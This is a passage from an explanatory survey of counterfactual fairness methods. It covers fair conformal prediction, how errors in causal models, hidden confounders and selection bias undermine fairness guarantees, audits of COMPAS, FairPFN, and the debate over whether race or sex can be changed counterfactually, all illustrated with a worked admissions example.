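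Such a set inherits any unfairness in f. With a threshold of 1.5, the university applicant with U = 1 would get the interval from 0.5 to 3.5 in the world where A = 0, and from 2.5 to 5.5 where A = 1. Guldogan and colleagues make the sets fair by combining the scores from the two worlds with a symmetric function:

fair score = mean of |f(x, a) − y| and |f(x′, a′) − y|

Every possible outcome then has the same score in both worlds, so the sets match. The applicant's predictions in the two worlds are 2 and 4. An outcome of 5 has scores of 3 and 1, and an outcome of 1 has scores of 1 and 3, so both average to 2. With a threshold of 2, the interval runs from 1 to 5 in both worlds. The coverage guarantee still holds because the procedure calibrates the threshold with the averaged scores.

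Guldogan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary conformal prediction built on fair point predictors. They also tried the union of the ordinary sets from both worlds. The table shows the average interval length for the two numerical outcomes and the average number of labels for the two classification tasks. The target coverage was 97.5% for the biographies and 90% elsewhere.

| Method | Simulated outcomes | Law school grades | Ten classes | Biographies |
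|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets, unfair | 2.03 | 2.85 | 2.03 | 3.31 |
| Union of both worlds' sets | 3.25 | 3.57 | 3.12 | 3.88 |
| Built on U alone | 3.45 | 2.97 | 2.70 | not available |
| Built on the mean features | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.70 | 3.38 |
| Built on plug-in blending | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.53 | 3.47 |
| Fair scores, mean | 2.97 | 3.11 | 2.54 | 3.49 |

The union is fair but larger than necessary, and it covered about 94% of outcomes in the first three tasks instead of 90%. Sets built on fair scores were about as small as those built on plug-in blending, except for law school grades, where they were 5% longer.

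The group shares probably explain much of that difference. Fair scores treat both worlds equally, so the university applicant's interval is centred on 3. Plug-in blending instead predicts 2.5, because three quarters of applicants have A = 0. An interval centred further from most people's outcomes must be longer to cover them.

The larger or smaller of the two scores can also replace their mean. For law school grades, all three versions gave intervals of the same average length. This makes sense because the gap between the two predictions was the same for every student, so each version produces an interval around their midpoint, and calibration determines its width.

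Guldogan and colleagues emphasise that their method keeps the accuracy of the original predictor, but it also keeps that predictor's unfairness. In the law school test, the sets were identical in both worlds, but the gap between the underlying point predictions was still 0.723. A university that ranked applicants by those predictions would gain nothing from the fair sets. The sets can also differ between worlds if the procedure fills empty ones with the original predictor's top-ranked label, as happened with the larger-score version in the ten-class task.

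### What each method needs

The methods require different things from their users. The table covers only the case where any causal model or generator a method needs is already available.

| Method | Causal knowledge | New training | A at prediction time | Group shares | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-descendants and U | Equations or a model for U; for observed non-descendants, only which features A affects | Yes | To infer U | No | Exact if U can be recovered |
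| Mixed representation | A generator and U | Yes | Yes | No | Exact with exact recovery |
| Plug-in blending | A generator | No | Yes | For best accuracy | Exact with exact counterfactuals |
| Gap penalty | Counterfactuals for the training data | Yes | Only if the predictor uses A | No | Usually approximate |
| Rank matching | A model for ability | No, but needs calibration data | Yes | For best accuracy | Equal distributions at each ability level, approximately |
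| Fair conformal scores | A generator | No, but needs calibration data | Yes | No | Exact for sets, not for point predictions |

Fair conformal scores, like plug-in blending, require one run of the predictor for each value of the protected attribute, which takes a lot of computation when the attribute combines several characteristics.

Most of these methods need A at prediction time, which can rule them out. Boonen and colleagues note that the European Union prohibits insurers from using gender to calculate premiums, and that many insurers therefore do not collect it. Such an insurer could not infer U from features that gender affects, or generate a customer's counterfactual features in the usual way. It could still use a predictor that was trained with a penalty and does not take A as an input, but it would need data that include gender to train it.

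## What happens when the causal model is wrong

Nearly all of these methods need counterfactual features or an estimate of the background variables U, and both come from a causal model. If that model is wrong, a predictor can pass every check based on it and still give people different predictions in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

### Why data cannot settle the counterfactuals

Suppose the university also records whether applicants passed an advanced course. The pass rate is 50% for applicants with A = 0 and 70% for those with A = 1, who attended better-funded schools. A is independent of the background variables. At least two causal models fit these figures.

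| Applicants who would pass | Model in which better schools never hurt | Model in which they help some and hurt others |
|---|---|---|
| With either kind of school | 50% | 20% |
| Only with a better-funded school | 20% | 50% |
| Only with a less well-funded school | 0% | 30% |
| With neither | 30% | 0% |

A predictor that outputs 1 for applicants who passed and 0 for the rest has an average gap of 0.2 if better schools never hurt any applicant, but 0.8 if they help some and hurt others.

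As with the two potential scores in Silva's counterexample, more data would not help the university choose between the models. Randomly assigning children to schools would not help either, because each child would still attend only one kind of school.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can produce the same data, so even experiments on every variable cannot generally confirm the counterfactuals. They advise modellers to test what they can, treat the rest as conjecture, and revise the model if, for example, someone later measures a hidden variable.

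One could instead settle for a requirement that experiments can check, such as that the average prediction be the same whether everyone is assigned A = 0 or everyone is assigned A = 1. Kusner and colleagues reject this option because the average could stay the same even if half the population were treated much worse and the other half much better.

Often the modeller does not know which variables affect which. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) argues that statistical measures alone cannot separate the mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data. At Berkeley, men were 14% more likely than women to be admitted, but this figure does not show how much of the disparity came from admissions decisions that depended on sex and how much from the departments men and women chose. A causal graph, which shows the variables as points and their direct effects as arrows,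 helps with such questions but may not determine the counterfactuals. For instance, both models in the advanced course example have the same graph, in which A and U affect the result.

### How errors reach the prediction

Small errors in the counterfactual features need not do much harm. Zhou and colleagues prove this for plug-in blending, which averages a person's real and counterfactual predictions. If the generated features are always within e of the true counterfactual ones, and the starting predictor changes by at most L per unit change in the features, then the average gap between the blended predictions for a person and for their counterfactual is at most L × e.

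This is because each world's blended prediction is a weighted average of two outputs, one for the A = 0 version of the person and one for the A = 1 version. Going from one world to the other swaps which version is real and which is generated, so each output changes by at most L × e, and the average also changes by at most that much.

Suppose the university estimates the benefit of better schools as 2.1 points instead of 2, so e = 0.1. The best unconstrained predictor, 2X − 2A, changes by 2 for each point of preparation, so L = 2 and the gap can be at most 0.2. For the applicant with A = 0 and X = 1, the generated preparation is 3.1 and the blended prediction is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4.2 = 2.55. In the other world, the applicant has A = 1 and X = 3, the generated preparation is 0.9, and the blended prediction is 0.75 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.35. The gap between the two predictions is 0.2, the maximum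 possible.

For squared loss, Zhou and colleagues also bound how far the risk can rise above that of the best fair predictor:

Var(A) L²e² + 2 Var(A) L e × E|m₁ − m₀|

Here m₀ and m₁ are again the expected outcomes for the two versions of a person. At the university, the bound is 0.0075 + 0.15 = 0.1575. The actual increase, from 0.75 to 0.9075, equals the bound.

An error in the other direction is harder to notice, because it improves accuracy. If the university estimated the benefit as 1.9 points, the gap would again be 0.2, but the excess risk would fall to 0.61, below the minimum for a fair predictor.

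The other methods do no better with the wrong estimate. With a benefit of 2.1 points, a linear predictor trained on the estimated U has a gap of 0.196 and an excess risk of 0.906. Adding the mean of the real and counterfactual preparation again changes nothing. A linear predictor trained with a very heavy penalty on the gap approaches the same result.

Random errors reduce accuracy much less than systematic ones. Suppose the generator is right on average but makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Blending then has an average gap of about 0.13, and its excess risk rises by only 0.0075, because the errors partly cancel across applicants.

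The bound on the gap holds for any starting predictor, not just the best one. But it depends on the largest error for any person, which nobody can measure without knowing the true counterfactuals. The bound is also of little use when the model gets the kind of effect wrong. If the university assumes that better schools never hurt applicants, but they help some and hurt others, the generated course result is completely wrong for many people.

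### Hidden common causes

A causal model can also be wrong because it omits something that affects several features. Suppose better-funded schools raise earlier grades by one point, and an entrance test score equals earlier grades plus a personal factor. Private tutoring, which the university does not record, raises both grades and test scores, so the unobserved factors behind them are correlated. Each factor has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5.

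If the university regresses test scores on grades alone, it gets a slope of 1.42 instead of 1, because the slope also includes an effect of tutoring. The model then implies that better schools raise test scores by 1.42 points, when they really raise them by 1. The residual test score, which should be the same in both worlds, differs by 0.42.

If the regression also includes A, the coefficients are 1.5 for grades and −0.5 for A. The true values are 1 and 0, but together the estimates give the correct total effect of 1, and the residual is the same in both worlds. In a linear model like this one, hidden common causes of the features do no harm as long as the model lets A affect every feature directly. With curved relationships, the errors may not cancel.

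Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure how much fairness a predictor could lose in this way. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a model that assumes independent error terms for the features, and train a predictor on those error terms.
2. Choose a correlation between the error terms, and refit the equations to the same data with this correlation built in.
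3. Generate each person's counterfactual features from the refitted equations.
4. Run the original predictor on these features, and average the squared differences from its real predictions.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 with different correlations shows how quickly fairness deteriorates as the correlation grows. A modeller can also start from the largest acceptable gap, find the smallest correlation that would produce it, and ask experts whether a hidden cause of that strength is plausible. With three or more features, a program searches for the most harmful set of correlations within a chosen limit. Setting every correlation to the limit does not always work, because some combinations are impossible. For example, a variable cannot have a correlation of 0.8 with each of two uncorrelated variables.

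Kilbertus and colleagues tested the procedure on the law school data and on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, with race as the protected attribute. In the staff survey, the predictor estimated a person's health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation. In both datasets, unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, changed little over a wide middle range (about 0.1 to 0.9 for the law students) and rose again at the highest correlations. They suspect that a slight misfit of the model caused the early rise and that numerical problems caused the late one.

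At every correlation tested, the fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than ordinary predictors with or without race as an input. However, the comparison used a different measure for the ordinary predictors, the mean squared distance from the fair predictor's output rather than from their own counterfactual predictions. In the university example, that measure would give the best unconstrained predictor a score of 0.75, although its squared gap is 4. The comparison may therefore have understated how unfair the ordinary predictors were.

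### Who gets into the data

The tests by Kilbertus and colleagues vary the correlation between features' error terms but keep A independent of those terms. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that this independence usually fails, because most datasets cover only a selected part of the population.

Independence between sex and the background variables implies that if the men who applied to law school had been born female, their grades and test scores as a group would look just like those of the women who really applied. But in the 1950s, many of those men would not have gone to college had they been born female. The women who did apply had overcome barriers that the men never faced, so the two groups probably differed in their background variables. This can happen even if sex is independent of everything else at birth.

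Suppose selection leaves applicants from better-funded schools half a point less diligent on average. As with transport matching, a modeller who assumes diligence is independent of school funding will estimate the benefit of better schools as 1.5 points instead of 2. Plug-in blending then predicts 2U + 0.25 for applicants with A = 0 and 2U + 1.25 for those with A = 1. The two groups have the same distribution of predictions, but every applicant's actual and counterfactual predictions differ by 1.

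Fawkes and colleagues prove that any predictor that is counterfactually fair under a causal model that assumes independence satisfies demographic parity on the data the model fits, even if the model is wrong. They argue that when the model is wrong, demographic parity is the only guarantee left.

They also derive a test that can sometimes show that independence fails. The census income data include only people who meet fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning over $100 a year. By their estimate, a woman in the general population was 0.475 times as likely as a man to be included. If independence held, the same ratio would apply between each type of woman in the data and her male counterpart. But a woman in the census who meets the rules is certain to be included, so her male counterpart would need an inclusion probability of 1/0.475, or about 2.1, which is impossible.

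Therefore, if sex is as good as random in the general population, no causal model with independent background variables can give the true counterfactuals for sex in these data. Many experiments on counterfactual fairness use the same census records. For the law school data, the corresponding limit is 0.753, so independence fails if women with some set of features had a greater than 0.753 chance of being included. Independence could still fail even if no such group exceeded the limit.

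One could try to avoid this problem by imagining that A changes only at application, after selection has taken place. Earlier grades and test scores are fixed by then, so only the recorded attribute would change. CAFP makes this comparison, which ignores any earlier disadvantage.

### Requiring fairness under several models

If several causal models are plausible, a modeller can ask for fairness under all of them. Russell and colleagues proposed this in *When Worlds Collide* (2017). Their training objective adds the following penalty to the prediction loss:

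λ × sum over models of the average of max(0, gap − ε)

The method assumes that at least one of the causal models is close to the truth. The tolerance ε is the largest gap between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions that goes unpenalised. Without a tolerance, the predictor can become much less accurate.

Suppose the university cannot tell from its records whether better schools add two points to preparation, or add 1.5 points for applicants who would have been half a point better prepared anyway. A linear predictor that is exactly fair under both explanations must give the same output at two levels of preparation half a point apart. It can do so only by ignoring preparation, which raises the excess risk to 4.75.

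With a tolerance of 0.5, the university could use 2X − 3.5A plus a constant. This predictor has a gap of 0.5 under either model. Its excess risk is 0.42, lower than the 0.75 for exact fairness under the two-point model, because the tolerance allows some of the advantage from better schools to remain.

*Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) combines experts' models instead. Each expert draws a causal graph, and a voting rule decides which arrows to keep in a shared graph. The method then removes the protected attribute and its descendants. Each expert's model makes a prediction from the remaining features, averaging over the removed ones, and a decision-maker combines these predictions.

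Zennaro and Ivanovska cite a theorem that no rule for voting on arrows can meet four conditions at once: it works for every possible set of causal graphs, it never produces circular causation, it decides each arrow only from the experts' opinions on that arrow, and it doesn't simply copy one expert. They drop the requirement to decide each arrow separately, and consider arrows close to the prediction first.

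In one invented example, two professors, Alice and Bob, score applicants for a doctoral programme. For a woman and a man with identical records, Alice's model gives the woman 4.72 and the man 2.72, while Bob's gives the woman 3.34 and the man 2.84. After the adjustment, Alice's model gives both applicants 3.02 and Bob's gives both 2.31.

These equal scores do not show counterfactual fairness. In both professors' equations, gender affects work experience, so an applicant's counterfactual would not have an identical record. In Alice's, gender also affects the applicant's university department, which affects their final mark. Bob's equations don't include that effect, so the vote dropped the arrow from gender to department, and the final predictor used both department and mark. Under Alice's equations, that predictor is still unfair. Zennaro and Ivanovska also describe a version that, before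 the vote, removes any feature that descends from gender in any expert's graph. It would have dropped both department and mark.

### Reporting a range instead of one answer

When the data fit many causal models, an auditor can report the range of possible effects. For the predictor based on the advanced course, the average gap could be from 0.2 to 0.8. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates such ranges for more complicated cases. Its method assesses an existing predictor but does not produce a fair one.

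An algorithm first finds causal graphs that fit the data, and the user discards any that contradict existing knowledge. For each remaining graph, the method repeatedly draws equations and hidden-variable distributions that fit the data, and calculates the effect of A each time. It then reports the interval containing the middle 95% of the results. The observed features must be categorical. Rho and colleagues prove that each hidden variable then needs only a limited number of values, such as 17 when four binary observed variables share hidden causes.

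In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true effects. But an interval depends on how the method samples models as well as on the data. Among models that fit equally well, those the method is more likely to draw have more influence on where the middle 95% lies.

Rho and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a score above 5. The method attributed the whole difference, between 23 and 28 points, to shared causes of race and the score. If that were right, COMPAS would be counterfactually fair with respect to race by Kusner and colleagues' definition.

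This conclusion follows from the graph, which has no causal path from race to the score. The narrow interval does not account for uncertainty about whether such a path exists. Where the graph did allow an effect, the intervals were much wider. For women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, being male would have raised the probability of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. For women charged with a felony who had more than two prior offences, it would have lowered the probability by 2 to 41 points.

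Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, focus on uncertainty about the causal graph. They resample the data many times, use an algorithm to infer causal graphs from each sample, and fit linear equations to every graph. They then measure how many people's predicted class would change under each graph. They assume no hidden common causes.

In one test, the researchers audited a logistic regression on artificial data, looking at people it placed in the negative class. With no restrictions on the graph, an average of 21% would have switched class if A were different, with a range of 0–60%. When they specified that A comes before the other features, the average rose to 58% and the range narrowed to 50–67%. When they instead ruled out an effect of A on one of the two features, the average fell to 0.4%, with a range of 0–7%. A narrow range shows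 that the candidate graphs agree, but they may agree only because of an assumption the user imposed.

Valério and colleagues also used the Florida court records behind the COMPAS study and trained their own classifiers without race as an input. They specified that race, age and sex come before the other features. Of the white defendants whom logistic regression predicted would not reoffend, 25% to 29% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been African-American.

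The two studies audit different predictors, but their assumptions explain much of why one finds no effect of race and the other finds a large one. If race comes first in the causal order and there are no hidden common causes, any link between race and prior offences must be an effect of race, whereas a hidden common cause could produce the same link without any such effect.

Valério and colleagues mention a more cautious approach, which is to build the predictor only from features that the partly known graph shows are not descendants of A. This is a version of level 1, so it may leave few features to use.

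### Learning from synthetic causal models

*FairPFN* introduces a model of the same name that does not require a causal graph from the user. Its developers trained it, a type of neural network called a transformer, on data from about 1.5 million randomly generated causal models. Each causal model produced an ordinary dataset, in which a binary protected attribute could influence the features and the outcome, and a fair version of the outcome with that influence removed. The network learned to predict the fair outcome from the ordinary data.

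To use the network, a modeller supplies a new dataset and specifies which column is the protected attribute. The network then makes predictions without further training. In effect, it averages over the causal models that could explain the data, giving more weight to those that fit well and were common in its training.

The training target is sometimes less accurate than the best fair prediction. If the university removed the influence of better schools from its equations, the target would be 2U. The best fair prediction is 2U + 0.5, where the 0.5 accounts for the quarter of applicants who did attend such schools. The excess risk is 1.0 for 2U and 0.75 for 2U + 0.5.

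The developers tested FairPFN on 600 artificial datasets. In 40% of them, no other tested method, including some that had access to the true causal model, improved on its accuracy or fairness without doing worse on the other. FairPFN's predictions were close, on average, to the mean of the real and counterfactual predictions. The fairness measure was the average effect of A on the predictions, so opposite effects on different people could cancel out. The largest remaining effects, of up to about 0.2 in either direction, came mainly from datasets with fewer than 250 people.

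On the law school and census data, FairPFN's average effect was below 0.01. The largest gap for any individual was under 0.05 for law students and under 0.2 for the census. The developers generated the counterfactuals from causal graphs they had assumed, so these figures do not show that FairPFN would be fair if those graphs were wrong.

FairPFN therefore still relies on causal assumptions, but they come from its training data instead of the user. In all the artificial models it was trained on, the protected attribute had no causes. The developers found that when this assumption fails, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier, and a user without a causal model might not notice. FairPFN also corrects for only one attribute at a time. In the law school test with race as the protected attribute, its predictions were more strongly related to sex than the ordinary model's were.

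Pre-training also cannot solve the problem of the advanced course. Both models of the schools' effect fit the data equally well, so the choice between them would have to come from the artificial models used in training.

### Can race or sex change while the person stays the same?

Some critics argue that there may be no correct causal model for race or sex. Fawkes and colleagues summarise this objection for race. In the United States, a child's race is related to their family's education and wealth and to the neighbourhood where they are born, and it is unclear whether a counterfactual change of race should change these too.

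Fawkes and colleagues say the most popular view in the social sciences is that race is a social category that cannot be separated from historical differences in resources and opportunities. If that view is right, changing someone's race while keeping their circumstances the same may not make sense. But changing all those circumstances too might produce someone who has little in common with the original person to compare.

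If race is instead a trait separate from these circumstances, the comparison makes more sense, but race is then correlated with background variables it does not cause. Adding the parents' race to the protected attributes only moves the problem back a generation, because the parents' race is related to their own circumstances in the same way. Fawkes and colleagues note that similar questions arise for gender.

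Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to say that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for narrower changes that may be possible separately, even if nobody could make them all at once. They add that claims that unfairness is real themselves depend on plausible causal chains from race to outcomes.

The modeller still has to choose which changes to include, and the choice affects the predictions. Suppose applicants of one race are three points better prepared on average, two because of their schools and one because of the neighbourhoods where they were born. If changing an applicant's race also changes their school, the university should subtract two points from these applicants' preparation. If it changes their neighbourhood as well, the university should subtract three. A predictor that rises by two for each point of preparation and is exactly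 fair under one of these choices has a gap of two under the other.
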